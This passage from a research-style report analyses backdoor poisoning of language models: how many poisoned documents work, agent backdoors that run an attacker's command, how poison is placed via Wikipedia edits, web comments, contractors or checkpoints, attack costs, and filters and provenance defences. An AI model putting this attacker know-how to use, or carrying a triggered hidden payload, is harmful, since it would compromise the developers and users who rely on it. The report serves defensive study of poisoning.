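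Their tentative explanation is that a model has to take a certain number of successive training steps on poisoned data. Fifty poisoned examples contribute to only one adjustment of the model if they are in the same batch, but to 50 if they are spread across 50 batches. In another experiment, every example in a batch was poisoned, and the model reached a high ASR after four batches. Those batches contained 4,096 examples in total, far more than the 250 documents that were enough for the gibberish payload.

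An attacker who plants documents on the web would rarely waste examples this way. With Pythia's batch size, a 13-billion-parameter model would take about 124,000 steps to train on 260 billion tokens, so nearly all of 250 randomly scattered documents would fall in separate batches.

The experiment with wholly poisoned batches also tested whether the amount of earlier clean training matters. Souly and colleagues started from versions of Pythia saved after 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 of its 143,000 training steps, and used the same learning rate each time. All three learned the backdoor after about the same number of poisoned batches. The equation that symbolic regression produced for the Pythia results contains no term for dataset size:

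ASR = 0.0047^(0.37^β)

The poison count β appears to be measured in batches here, because the equation gives 14% for β = 1 and 90% for β = 4.

Clean training after the poison has more effect. When the researchers continued training on clean text alone, the ASR fell slowly. Wei and colleagues found something similar when they inserted passages into pretraining data to study memorisation. A model trained on the passages only in the first quarter of training had forgotten them by the end, while one trained on them only in the last quarter retained more than one trained on them throughout. An attacker who publishes web pages cannot choose when they appear in training, but with random placement, some of the poison will probably come late.

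The poison did not noticeably reduce Pythia's general ability. On seven standard tests, the backdoored model scored within one percentage point of the original.

### Why clean text dilutes the poison so little

Clean text rarely contains the trigger, which probably explains much of this. A model trained on a billion clean documents learns how to continue ordinary text, but it gets no direct evidence about what should follow a string that appears in none of them.

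Unlike backdoor poison, poison without a trigger affects the same predictions that clean text does. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) corrupted part of the pretraining data at random and measured how much worse the models became at predicting clean text. The relative increase in perplexity was close to C·εᵃ, where ε is the poisoning rate and C and a are fitted to the results. Both fitted values grew with model size and changed during training. They used higher poisoning rates than the backdoor studies and tested no trigger, so their formula cannot predict how much poison a backdoor needs.

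*Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (Seddik and Seddik, 2026) gives a mathematical reason why a backdoor might need only a small share of the data. The paper analyses a classifier that sorts points into two groups. The attacker takes a fraction π of one group, shifts those points by a distance α in a chosen direction (the trigger), and gives them the other group's label.

A linear classifier learns a weight in the trigger direction proportional to πα, where π is the fraction of training data that is poisoned and α is the strength of the trigger. The trigger moves an input a distance α in that direction, so its effect on the classification is proportional to πα². An attacker who uses a hundredth of the poison therefore needs a trigger ten times as strong to get the same effect.

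Seddik and Seddik then add a simple learned feature that responds to the square of the distance moved. The weight on this feature grows with πα², where π is the fraction of poisoned data and α is the trigger's strength. The feature's response to a triggered input grows with α², so the total effect is proportional to πα⁴. With a hundredth of the poison, the trigger has to be only about 3.2 times as strong to have the same effect. Experiments with small image classifiers showed the same advantage for networks that learn features, as language models do.

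The theory fits the finding that very low poisoning rates can work, but it does not explain why the number of poisoned documents needed should stay constant. It assumes unlimited data, so it measures poison only as a fraction of the data, and a lower fraction requires a stronger trigger. The poisoning rate fell by a factor of 22 between Souly and colleagues' smallest and largest models. Under the theory, the trigger would have to be about 2.2 times as strong to compensate, but they used the same trigger throughout.

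### A backdoor that makes an agent run a command

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (October 2026), Hu, Hu and colleagues tested a more dangerous payload, a command that would let the attacker run software on the user's machine. They pretrained Qwen3 models with 0.6 billion, 1.7 billion and 4 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens of web text, then turned each model into an agent that carries out requests by issuing commands to a computer.

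Only the pretraining data was poisoned. The later, clean training consisted of supervised fine-tuning on about 144,000 examples, then direct preference optimisation on about 9,400 pairs of answers, and finally reinforcement learning on 200 command-line tasks with answers that software could check.

The researchers compared triggers that are rare strings, which the attacker has to plant in something the agent reads, with triggers that are natural text a victim's own request might contain. The table gives results averaged over three runs, at a poisoning rate of 0.1% and after all the clean training. In the "any of 32" columns, a prompt counts as a success if at least one of 32 responses contained the payload.

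| Model | Natural trigger, any of 32 | Natural trigger, each response | Rare trigger, any of 32 | Rare trigger, each response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 10.9% | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 50.9% | 10.5% | 1.8% |

The reported attack success rate of about 92% is therefore the chance of at least one success in 32 attempts. A user who triggered the backdoor once would get the payload about half the time. The 32 attempts all repeat the same prompt, and some prompts were much more likely than others to produce the payload. In one run with the rare trigger, 4% of responses contained it. If every prompt had the same 4% chance at each attempt, 73% of prompts would succeed at least once in 32 attempts, but only 20% did.

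Results also varied widely between runs that differed only in their random seed. For the 1.7-billion-parameter model with the natural trigger, the "any of 32" figure ranged from 24% to 84%. The style of the poisoned documents mattered even more. Another style, with the same number of tokens, gave the 4-billion-parameter model an attack success rate of only 3.2% with the natural trigger.

The clean training did not remove the backdoor. Right after pretraining, the 4-billion-parameter model rarely produced the payload with the rare trigger, and its results with the natural trigger varied widely, because it had not yet learned the conversation format used in the tests. Fine-tuning taught it the format, and its attack success rate with the natural trigger rose to 92.0%. The rate was 91.3% after preference training and 92.7% after reinforcement learning. Without a trigger, the fully trained models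 produced the payload in at most 0.06% of responses, and their general abilities matched those of unpoisoned models.

Hu, Hu and colleagues also lowered the poisoning rate for the 4-billion model. They had enough compute for only one run at each rate.

| Poisoning rate | Poisoned tokens | Poisoned documents | ASR, any of 32 | ASR, each response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 100 million | About 500,000 | 20.0% | 3.96% |
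| 0.01% | 10 million | 50,000 | 0.8% | 0.04% |
| 0.0005% | 500,000 | 2,500 | 1.4% | 0.07% |

These runs used the rare trigger, so their figures are not comparable with the 92.7% for the natural trigger. The 1.4% at the lowest rate comes from about 14 of 1,000 prompts, or about 22 of 32,000 responses. The effect is probably real, because the same model never produced the payload on those tasks without the trigger. But it is too weak to help most attackers, and the higher ASR at the lower rate shows how much chance affects single runs.

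### Whether a harder payload needs more poison

Across the two studies, a backdoor that runs a command appears to need about 2,000 times as many poisoned documents as one that produces gibberish (500,000 compared with 250). The difference in tokens is smaller, about 240 times (100 million compared with 420,000), because Hu, Hu and colleagues' documents averaged only 200 tokens.

Hu, Hu and colleagues tried 250 poisoned documents in five runs that covered all three model sizes, and the payload never appeared when the agents were tested. However, those documents contain about 50,000 tokens, an eighth of what Souly and colleagues used. Four runs with 2,500 documents allow a closer comparison, because they used slightly more poisoned text than Souly and colleagues needed to make models produce gibberish. The attack success rate after all the training was still between 0% and 1.4%.

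The clean training could partly explain why the command needed so much more poisoned text than gibberish did, because Souly and colleagues tested for gibberish straight after pretraining. It probably isn't the whole explanation, because Zhang and colleagues found that a gibberish payload survived supervised fine-tuning and preference training at a poisoning rate of 0.001%, or about 1 million tokens.

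Fine-tuning experiments give similar results. *SilentCall* planted a backdoor that makes an agent issue a hidden tool call, and counted a run as successful if the attack success rate reached 90%. No run succeeded with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when they made up nearly half of the data. Success became common at about 1,000. GPT-3.5 needed only 50 to 90 examples to learn to switch languages.

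The amount of poison the agent backdoor needs is still very uncertain. With the natural trigger, the more effective one, the backdoor failed in the 4-billion-parameter model at 250 documents and worked at about 500,000. The researchers tested nothing in between, so the minimum could be a few thousand or a few hundred thousand. The effect of writing style also suggests that an attacker with better documents might need fewer.

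### Count or rate

The evidence suggests that gibberish and the switch to German each take a fixed number of poisoned examples. The agent experiments cannot show whether this also holds for harder payloads. Hu, Hu and colleagues put the same 50,000 documents with the rare trigger into three datasets, each with about 25 tokens per model parameter.

| Model | Training tokens | Poisoning rate | ASR, any of 32 |
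|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 15 billion | 0.07% | 0.6% |
| 1.7 billion | 40 billion | 0.025% | 20.8% |
| 4 billion | 100 billion | 0.01% | 0.8% |

If only the number of documents mattered, the results should be similar. If the poisoning rate mattered most, the smallest model should have the highest ASR. Neither pattern appears, but each result comes from a single run, so chance could easily explain this. The 1.7-billion-parameter model had a much higher ASR here than in the main experiment, where ten times as many documents in 100 billion tokens gave an average of 4.0%.

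Graf and colleagues provide more consistent evidence, although their poison has no trigger and only shifts a model's preference between two companies. They pretrained five models, ranging from 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters, on about 40 tokens per parameter at three poisoning rates. Some pairs of models were trained on nearly the same amount of poison at rates that differed tenfold. The table shows how many percentage points the poison added to the share of comparisons in which the model preferred the attacker's choice.

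| Poisoned tokens, roughly | Smaller model | Shift | Larger model at a tenth of the rate | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 270,000 | 65 million, 0.01% | 9.5 | 709 million, 0.001% | 11.1 |
| 560,000 | 150 million, 0.01% | 16.0 | 1.3 billion, 0.001% | 11.2 |
| 2.7 million | 65 million, 0.1% | 18.6 | 709 million, 0.01% | 17.6 |
| 5.6 million | 150 million, 0.1% | 20.1 | 1.3 billion, 0.01% | 18.7 |

The shifts are similar in three of the four pairs, so the amount of poison predicts the effect better than its share of the data does. But the model with more clean data is also larger in every pair, so the effects of model size and clean data can't be separated. The same is true of Souly and colleagues' main experiment.

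Wei and colleagues tested how dataset size and model size each affect memorisation. They inserted book passages, biographies and test questions into pretraining data up to 256 times each, and trained models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on 100 billion or 500 billion tokens. At a given number of copies, the 8-billion-parameter model memorised less when it trained on the larger dataset. It also memorised more than the 1-billion-parameter model trained on the same data. This is consistent with the idea that the number of poisoned documents an attack needs stays constant because the effects of more data and a larger model cancel out.

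Adding clean data may weaken a backdoor less than it weakens memorisation of a passage, because ordinary web text contains many other biographies and questions that might interfere with the inserted ones, but hardly anything that resembles a rare trigger. The memorisation result is still a reason not to assume that a fixed number of poisoned documents will be enough when the dataset grows and the model does not.

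### What this implies for frontier models

Frontier models differ from the ones in these experiments in size and training. The largest pretrained model in any of the backdoor experiments had 13 billion parameters, while Kimi K2, whose weights are public, has about 1 trillion. Developers also train far beyond the Chinchilla-optimal 20 tokens per parameter, because a smaller model with more training is cheaper to run. The 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 trained on about 1,900 tokens per parameter, more than 90 times that amount. The models that Souly and colleagues trained from scratch used at most 40 tokens per parameter.

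Wei and colleagues' results suggest that dilution could matter when a model of fixed size is trained on more data. As a rough calculation, suppose the number of poisoned documents needed grew with the square root of the dataset's size. That number would have doubled between the smallest and largest datasets for Souly and colleagues' 600-million-parameter model, but Anthropic's charts show no such doubling. Even with growth that fast, a gibberish backdoor in the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 would need about 2,400 documents, compared with 8.9 million under the 0.1% assumption. The true relationship at that scale is unknown, but the 0.1% assumption would be correct only if dilution became much stronger than in any of the experiments.

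Attacks probably work better on larger models. Attack success rate rose with model size in nearly all of Hu, Hu and colleagues' main experiments, and they expect frontier models to be at least as vulnerable. They are extrapolating from three sizes, the largest of which is hundreds of times smaller than Kimi K2. In Graf and colleagues' experiments at a poisoning rate of 0.1%, however, the smallest model kept about 40% of the shift in preference after clean fine-tuning, while the two largest kept less than 15%. Both trends could be correct because the payloads differ, but it would be premature to conclude that larger models are generally easier to poison.

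An attack on a frontier model with a simple payload would probably take hundreds or thousands of poisoned documents rather than millions. No comparable estimate exists for payloads that make an agent run a command.

### Who pays for the pretraining

Training a 13-billion-parameter model on 260 billion tokens takes about 2 × 10²² FLOP. This estimate uses the formula 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens, which gives 6 × (13 × 10⁹) × (260 × 10⁹). The table lists the GPU-hours and dollar cost of this and other runs, assuming each GPU performs 400 trillion operations per second and costs $2.50 per hour.

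| Training | FLOP | GPU-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 300 more steps | 2.6 × 10¹⁹ | 18 | $45 |
| 600 million parameters, 12 billion tokens | 4.3 × 10¹⁹ | 30 | $75 |
| 2 billion, 40 billion tokens | 4.8 × 10²⁰ | 330 | $830 |
| 4 billion, 100 billion tokens | 2.4 × 10²¹ | 1,700 | $4,200 |
| 13 billion, 260 billion tokens | 2.0 × 10²² | 14,000 | $35,000 |
| All 72 of Souly and colleagues' models | 2.5 × 10²³ | 175,000 | $440,000 |
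| Llama 3, 8 billion, 15 trillion tokens | 7.2 × 10²³ | 500,000 | $1.25 million |

The estimates are realistic for the larger models. Hu, Hu and colleagues report that pretraining their 4-billion-parameter model took 4.5 days on 16 H200 GPUs, or 1,728 GPU-hours. Small models often use GPUs less efficiently, and the group's 0.6-billion-parameter model took about 70% longer than the same method predicts.

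In a real attack, the victim pays for pretraining. The 420,000 poisoned tokens account for about six cents of the $35,000 cost of pretraining a 13-billion-parameter model.

The attacker pays for compute only to test the attack beforehand. For a simple payload, a test on a small model is fairly informative, because the number of poisoned documents that works in a 600-million-parameter model also works in a 13-billion-parameter one. A $75 training run can therefore stand in for a $35,000 one. Resuming the training of a public model, as Souly and colleagues did with Pythia, costs even less.

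Rehearsing the agent backdoor is harder. The same poison had an attack success rate of 93% on the 4-billion-parameter model but only 13% on the 0.6-billion-parameter model, so a rehearsal on a small model could make a working attack look like a failure. The attacker would also have to repeat the test because results vary between runs. Three runs of the 4-billion-parameter model would cost about $14,000, including the clean training afterwards. A criminal group or a government could afford that, but it is hundreds of times the cost of the fine-tuning attacks researchers have carried out for less than $50.

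Each measurement requires a full pretraining run. The nine models with 13 billion parameters account for over 70% of the compute in Souly and colleagues' experiment. Hu, Hu and colleagues' main comparison required 36 pretraining runs, which took about 34,000 GPU-hours and would cost $86,000 at the same rate. Because of this expense, their experiments with less poison have only one run each. Testing three poison counts, with three runs for each, in an 8-billion-parameter model trained on as much data as Llama 3 would cost more than $11 million.

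## Getting poisoned data into a training set

A commercial language model priced at $10 per million tokens could write the 420,000 tokens of poison in the 250-document gibberish attack for about $4, and the victim pays for the training. For an attack this cheap, access to the training data is probably the scarcest resource. Most research does not address how an attacker gets that access. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) points out that a vast literature starts by assuming the attacker can already change the data.

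How hard it is for an attacker to gain access depends on whether they use public web text, a shared fine-tuning dataset, a job as a data contractor, or a published checkpoint (a saved copy of a model's weights).

### What control of web data costs

Carlini and colleagues studied ten large image datasets whose publishers distribute only lists of web addresses with captions. Users download the images themselves, sometimes years later. By then some of the domain names have expired, and anyone who buys one can serve different images from the same addresses. At 2023 prices, $60 a year would have bought control of at least 0.01% of LAION-400M or COYO-700M, two of the larger datasets. On the day COYO-700M was released, $1,000 would already have bought control of 0.1% of it.

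LAION-400M lists about 408 million images, so 0.01% of them is roughly 41,000, more than 160 times the 250 documents that were enough for a gibberish backdoor. Images and documents aren't equivalent, but Carlini and colleagues also tested how many images an attack needs. They trained a model on their own copy of the dataset with 1,000 images replaced. The model misclassified a chosen picture in 60% of cases, and a similar attack got a chosen picture flagged as unsafe in over 90% of cases. Both attacks targeted particular pictures and used no trigger.

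For language models, the more relevant estimate concerns Wikipedia, which publishes periodic snapshots of its text. A malicious edit can remain in a snapshot permanently even if volunteers undo it on the live site within minutes. Carlini and colleagues estimated from past edit records that an attacker could get malicious edits into 6.5% of English articles. They made no edits themselves, and they expect editing limits and bans to keep a real attacker below that figure. Estimates for other languages ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%.

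English Wikipedia had about 6.5 million articles in 2022, so 6.5% of them is about 420,000. A backdoor that makes a model output gibberish would need fewer than one in a thousand of those.

Zhang and colleagues calculate that 6.5% of Wikipedia amounts to 0.27% of Dolma, an open pretraining corpus of three trillion tokens, and Souly and colleagues repeat this figure. The 0.27% is probably much too high. Zhang and colleagues multiply 6.5% by 4.3%, which they give as Wikipedia's share of the data. But 4.3% of three trillion tokens is 129 billion, and English Wikipedia's articles contain only about 5 billion. Developers often repeat Wikipedia during training, but they would have to repeat it about 25 times to reach that share. The 6.5% is also a share of articles rather than tokens, and an edit may replace only part of an article.

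Wikipedia has 5 billion tokens, so 6.5% of it would be about 325 million tokens, or 0.01% of Dolma. That is over 700 times the amount of text in the gibberish attack, but only about three times the 100 million tokens that Hu, Hu and colleagues used for their strongest agent backdoor. An attacker with a harder payload might therefore need a large part of those 325 million tokens.

### When only some of the poison gets in

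An attacker who needs k documents in the final dataset must plant about k/p, where p is the fraction that survives collection, filtering and deduplication.

Graf and colleagues measured p for text that outsiders post in the comment sections of web pages. They sampled pages from a recent release of Common Crawl, a public archive that supplies most of the text in open pretraining corpora. They replaced real comments with poisoned ones in their own copies of the pages, then applied the text extraction and filters used for Dolma 3, a newer version of Dolma.

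| Stage | Share that gets through |
|---|---|
| The page has a comment section | 3.4% |
| The comment appears in the extracted text | 71.9% |
| The page passes rules on length, repetition and blocked sites | 28.8% |
| The page passes the English-language filters | 40.4% |
| The page passes the quality filter | 47.1% |
| All stages together | 0.13% |

If 0.13% of attempted comments end up in the corpus, getting 250 in takes about 190,000 attempts, which Graf and colleagues consider feasible with automated posting. Most of these attempts fail because the page has no comment section, which an attacker could see beforehand. About 4% of the comments that appear on a page make it into the corpus, so getting 250 in would take about 6,300 such comments.

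The three filters discarded most pages, but rarely because the comments were poisoned. Pages passed all three filters 7.2% of the time with their original comments and 5.5% of the time with poisoned ones, a difference that Graf and colleagues do not consider significant.

A real attacker would probably do worse than these figures suggest. The pages came from Common Crawl, so the measurement does not account for pages the crawler never visits. The posting was simulated, so no moderator or spam filter could delete anything. Some sites with comment sections also do not let strangers post.

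The comments were also short, averaging 37.5 words, or about 50 tokens, while Souly and colleagues' documents averaged 1,680 tokens. If a backdoor needs a certain amount of poisoned text, and not just a certain number of documents, matching the gibberish attack would take about 8,400 surviving comments. That means placing about 210,000 comments at a survival rate of 4%, or making more than 6 million attempts at 0.13%. Nobody has tested whether 250 comments of this length can plant a backdoor.

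The formula k/p also gives only an average. If each document survives independently, an attacker who plants enough for an average of 250 survivors will get fewer than 250 about half the time. Planting 14% more, for an average of 285, reduces the chance of falling short to about 2%. But similar documents may not survive independently, because one new rule or a better method of finding duplicates could remove them all, however many the attacker planted. Removing duplicates made no difference in Graf and colleagues' test, which compared whole pages and not the comments on them.

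Whether poisoned text survives into the training set also depends on how it is delivered and what it contains. Graf and colleagues found that automated advertisements are useless for poisoning text corpora because their content does not appear in the extracted text. Some developers have a language model rewrite web pages before training. In Graf and colleagues' tests, this rewriting removed gibberish but preserved about two-thirds of the false claims meant to change a model's beliefs. Zhang and colleagues expect that perplexity filters could also catch gibberish. Gibberish, the payload that needs the fewest documents, may therefore be among the least likely to survive, and the 250-document result may understate the effort needed when a developer rewrites or filters text in these ways.

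Graf and colleagues' figures are for an open pipeline. Commercial developers use their own filters, and there appear to be no published survival rates for those filters. Zhang and colleagues suggest that developers could plant harmless backdoors in their own large training runs and measure the results. Developers who added the test documents before filtering would also learn the survival rate.

### Filtering and provenance as a cost to the attacker

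A filter that catches only some poisoned documents still increases the number an attacker must plant. If it catches a fraction r of those that would otherwise survive, the attacker must plant k/(p(1 − r)) documents, where k is the number that must reach the training set and p is the fraction that would survive without the filter. The table uses p = 4%, the survival rate for comments already on a page.

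| Share of remaining poison that an extra filter catches | Comments to place if 250 must survive | Comments to place if 8,400 must survive |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6,300 | 210,000 |
| 90% | 63,000 | 2.1 million |
| 99% | 630,000 | 21 million |

Hu, Hu and colleagues argue that filters must catch almost all the poison. This is correct for an attacker who can place a great deal of text. If someone altered 420,000 Wikipedia articles, a filter would have to catch over 99.9% of them to leave fewer than 250. A much weaker filter could stop an attacker who can manage only a few thousand documents. Posting millions of comments would also attract attention, which may deter attackers more than the work involved.

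Developers have reasons not to filter training data too aggressively. Zhang and colleagues note that rule-based filters miss much of what they are meant to catch and can remove writing by or about marginalised groups. There are too many documents for people to check individually, and poison that reads like ordinary prose, as some of Hu, Hu and colleagues' documents did, is hard for an automatic filter to detect.

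Developers can also select data by provenance, meaning where it came from and whether anyone has changed it since. Hu, Hu and colleagues recommend preferring trusted sources and giving less weight to anonymous web text. This makes it harder for an attacker to insert poisoned data, but a developer who needs trillions of tokens can't easily do without anonymous text.

For the image datasets, Carlini and colleagues proposed that publishers include a cryptographic hash of each image, a short code that changes if the file changes in any way. Anyone downloading the dataset can then discard images that no longer match. Maintainers of six of the datasets added hashes after the researchers contacted them, and the researchers added a hash-checking option to the most widely used download tool. But three large datasets released in 2023, after the first version of the paper, had no hashes.

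The hash check also discards a lot of data. Of the 3.3 million images in one dataset from 2018, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. Most of the others had presumably changed for harmless reasons, such as resizing. A developer who enforced the check would lose 1.8 million images to exclude what might be a few hundred poisoned ones.

The proposed defence for Wikipedia was to record articles in a random order, or to hold each snapshot back while trusted editors undid vandalism. Carlini and colleagues estimated that extending the review time from five minutes to a day would raise the share of malicious edits undone from 50% to 90%. An attacker who needed 250 surviving edits would then have to make 2,500 instead of 500. Researchers at Wikimedia, the organisation behind Wikipedia, acknowledged the weakness, but Carlini and colleagues do not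 report that Wikimedia changed its procedure.

Neither defence works for Common Crawl, which has no trusted original to compare pages with and no editors to review changes. Carlini and colleagues suggest trusting information only if it appears on many separate websites, so that an attacker would have to poison many of them, but they leave the details to future work.

### Fine-tuning datasets and contractors

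Developers who use a public fine-tuning dataset usually download all of it, so if it is poisoned, nearly all the poison gets into their training set unless they filter the data. But they have to choose that dataset first, so the attacker must either offer one that people want to use or tamper with one they already use. Adding more poison does not help with either.

Microsoft's *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, November 2026) describes attacks on the supply chain for post-training, the fine-tuning and reinforcement learning that follow pretraining. It treats poisoned datasets and poisoned checkpoints as two ways to make a coding agent run an attacker's commands.

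Large developers' post-training data is harder to poison. Zhang and colleagues observe that companies often curate this data heavily and check it by hand, and Hu, Hu and colleagues assume that ordinary web users cannot access it. Smaller developers are probably more exposed because they rely more on public datasets.

An attacker could also take a contract job writing or rating training examples. No one seems to have measured how often a contractor's poisoned examples would pass review.

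One person could write enough poisoned examples for some attacks. GPT-3.5 needed at most 90 examples to learn the switch to German, which would take 15 hours to write at ten minutes each. The 1,200 examples that made coding agents misbehave reliably on unfamiliar projects would take 200 hours at the same rate, and a contractor might never receive that many assignments of the right kind.

The risk of discovery also rises quickly with the number of examples. Suppose that reviewers check a share s of a contractor's work, and recognise a poisoned example with probability d when they see one. The chance that all k poisoned examples escape notice is

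(1 − sd)ᵏ

If reviewers check 5% of the examples and recognise one in ten of the poisoned ones they see, there is a 64% chance that they find none of 90 poisoned examples. With 1,200 poisoned examples, that chance is 0.2%. If reviewers recognise half of the poisoned examples they see, the chance that they find none of 90 is 10%.

An attacker who posts poisoned text on the web can still succeed if filters remove 96% of it. A contractor who submits poisoned examples could lose the job, and all the examples already submitted, after one is discovered. Needing few poisoned examples therefore matters more to a contractor than to a web author, and harder payloads, which need more examples, are riskier for the contractor.

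### Published checkpoints

An attacker who distributes a backdoored checkpoint does not need to get data into anyone else's training set. The attacker must instead persuade people to use the model, or gain permission to change one they already use.

Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) describes a backdoor made by editing fewer than ten of a model's neurons, which requires the ability to change the stored weights. According to Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (2026), a compromised account, development pipeline or storage system could provide that access, which puts a company's own models at risk as well as those it downloads.

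Ordinary security software gives limited protection against backdoors. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) explains that a malware scanner can find malicious code packaged with a model, but a backdoor in the weights is a learned behaviour and contains no such code.

Microsoft recommends comparing every checkpoint with the model it claims to be based on, before deployment and after each update. Legitimate fine-tuning changes weights broadly, whereas planting a backdoor by editing neurons makes large changes in a few places. The comparison requires a copy of the original weights and confidence about where they came from. It would not help if the original model's publisher were the attacker. It may also miss a backdoor planted by ordinary fine-tuning, which would presumably change the weights just as broadly.

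Microsoft also found that advanced AI agents could spot the edited neurons. In ITPro's *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’*, Kevin Kirkwood, security chief at Exabeam, objected that Microsoft had not published detection rates, false-alarm rates or costs. He also doubted that catching experimental edits shows the method would work against an attacker who tries to evade it.

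### Demonstrations and real incidents

There appears to be no publicly confirmed case of a criminal or a government planting a backdoor in a widely used language model by poisoning its training data. The attacks described so far are demonstrations by researchers and security companies. Microsoft says it has not seen attackers use its neuron-editing technique.

To check whether anyone had already bought lapsed domains to poison image datasets, Carlini and colleagues searched two datasets for domains that had changed owners and now served different images. In one, the only match belonged to a speculator showing advertisements. In the other, they found no malicious domains, but they examined only a sample of the millions of domains whose images had changed. The search dates from 2022 and covered images, so it provides little evidence about text collected since.

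Attacks on the software that AI developers use are well documented. On November 17, 2026, an attacker published two malicious versions of Microsoft's official toolkit for building AI agents on the Python Package Index, a public software repository. Help Net Security's *Credential stealer slipped into Microsoft’s official Python agent framework* (2026) reports that the package has about 190,000 downloads a month. The added code copied passwords and access keys, including those for Hugging Face. After the repository blocked one version, the attacker uploaded another.

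This incident shows that an attacker can gain control of a trusted publishing channel, the kind of access that several of the attacks above require. It involved no poisoned data or backdoored model. Someone with stolen Hugging Face credentials could also replace a model or dataset under its owner's name, if the account had permission to do so. Help Net Security does not report that anyone did this.

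A lack of known cases is weak evidence that no attacks have taken place. Banerjee, writing about sabotage of AI systems for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's compute team, warns of survivorship bias, because the most successful operations never become public and victims are reluctant to publicise attacks. Victims are also especially likely to miss backdoors. But it is equally possible that attackers have had little reason to try, since stealing passwords through a software package produces results within hours.

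### Reaching more than one victim

An attacker who poisons one developer's training data may not reach another's. Developers collect different data, filter it differently and often keep both the data and the filters secret. A document that survives in Dolma 3 might fail another developer's quality filter, so an attacker can't assume that p is the same for every developer.

An attacker also has to get poisoned text online before the developer finishes collecting data, and outsiders rarely know when that is. In Carlini and colleagues' study, taking over lapsed domains would have affected only people who downloaded the images afterward. An attacker who poisons web text for a commercial model may have to wait until its release, perhaps many months later, to find out whether the attack worked. If it failed, the attacker has to wait for the next model to try again.

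One public text can enter many training sets. Common Crawl supplies 97% of the documents available for Dolma 3 and all of those in DCLM and FineWeb, two other open corpora. Zhang and colleagues say Wikipedia appears in virtually every pretraining mixture. Over six months, Carlini and colleagues counted more than 800 image dataset downloads that an attacker could have poisoned. They also found that other researchers had built smaller datasets from the largest ones.

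An attacker needs less effort per victim when several developers use the same data sources. If ten developers used the same crawl and similar filters, the 190,000 attempts needed to place 250 comments would work out at 19,000 per developer. Similarly, an attacker trains a popular checkpoint only once, however many people download it. A contractor must usually start again with each employer, unless a data supplier sells the same examples to several of them.

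These savings matter most to an attacker who does not care which models are affected. An attacker targeting one company's next model gains nothing from reaching the other nine developers, and still has to get enough poisoned data through that company's filters before a cutoff date the attacker doesn't know.

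## Whether the backdoor survives later training

Developers usually keep training a model after the stage that included the poisoned data. If that later training removes the backdoor, the number of poisoned examples used to plant it was too small for a real attack, so estimates of what an attack requires have to account for whether the backdoor survives.

How much later training a backdoor must survive depends on how the attacker inserts it. A backdoor from poisoned web text must survive the rest of pretraining and every stage after it, while one from poisoned fine-tuning data has fewer stages to survive. If the attacker publishes a finished model, the backdoor only has to survive any changes users make, and there are none if they run the model as downloaded.

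Most training after pretraining takes one of three forms. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model on example answers, and preference optimisation trains it on pairs of better and worse answers. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model produces its own answers or actions, and training makes the ones that earn a high reward more likely.

### What one clean training step does to a backdoor

Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, analyse how a single step of clean training affects a backdoor. Let L_b be the backdoor loss, which is low when the model is likely to produce the payload on triggered inputs. Let g_b be the gradient of that loss, g_c the gradient of the developer's clean loss, and η the size of the step. To a first approximation,

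L_b(θ − ηg_c) ≈ L_b(θ) − η(g_b · g_c)

If the dot product g_b · g_c is negative, the clean step raises the backdoor loss and weakens the backdoor. If it is close to zero, the step hardly changes the backdoor. If it is positive, the step lowers that loss and strengthens the backdoor.

Zhan and colleagues compared versions of a backdoored model and found that the attack success rate after supervised fine-tuning was higher when the backdoor started out stronger and when its gradient was more compatible with the gradient on clean data. The gradient comparison is an approximation that holds only for one small step, because both gradients change as the parameters move, so it cannot predict the result of thousands of steps. But it suggests that the effect of clean data on the backdoor depends on how the data relates to the payload.

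### Clean data unrelated to the payload

Souly and colleagues measured how the backdoor that makes Pythia switch to German faded during further pretraining. Once the ASR was close to 100%, they trained on clean text for at least 1,700 more steps, which is about 3.6 billion tokens or 1% of Pythia's pretraining. The ASR fell slowly, and its rate of decline depended on how they had mixed the poisoned data into the earlier batches. They tested only three mixtures and did not derive a general rule. One backdoor faded faster than another at first but was the stronger of the two after 3,000 steps.

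In a related run, Souly and colleagues trained a nearly finished Pythia on five batches containing only poisoned data, then completed the normal schedule with clean text. The ASR fell roughly with the logarithm of the number of clean steps. In such a decline, if the first 10 steps remove ten percentage points, the next 90 remove another ten, and the next 900 another ten. Clean training also made the backdoor more precise. Just after the poisoning, strings that resembled the trigger sometimes set off the payload, but this soon almost stopped. They note that this helps an attacker whose poison comes early, because the backdoor is then harder to detect.

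The 250-document count for gibberish already reflects this decay, because the researchers measured that backdoor at the end of pretraining. The backdoor also has little time to decay when the poisoned documents are scattered through training. If 250 documents fall at random among 124,000 training steps, the last one comes, on average, about 500 steps before the end.

Clean fine-tuning can remove a backdoor more completely. When Souly and colleagues put all the poison at the start of Llama-3.1-8B's fine-tuning, 100,000 clean examples brought the ASR close to zero, however many poisoned examples the model had seen. The clean examples were all harmless instructions, so none of them showed the model refusing the harmful requests that the backdoor had trained it to obey. In shorter runs, twenty poisoned examples had more effect at the start than at the end, so the harmless examples that followed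 had not erased everything the model learned from the poison.

This kind of cleaning takes little compute. If the 100,000 examples average 500 tokens, full fine-tuning of an 8-billion-parameter model takes about 100 minutes of H100 time, which costs about $4 at $2.50 per GPU-hour. However, the developer needs suitable data, and cleaning can make the model less capable. In one case, 1,000 clean examples nearly halved Llama's score on easy science questions.

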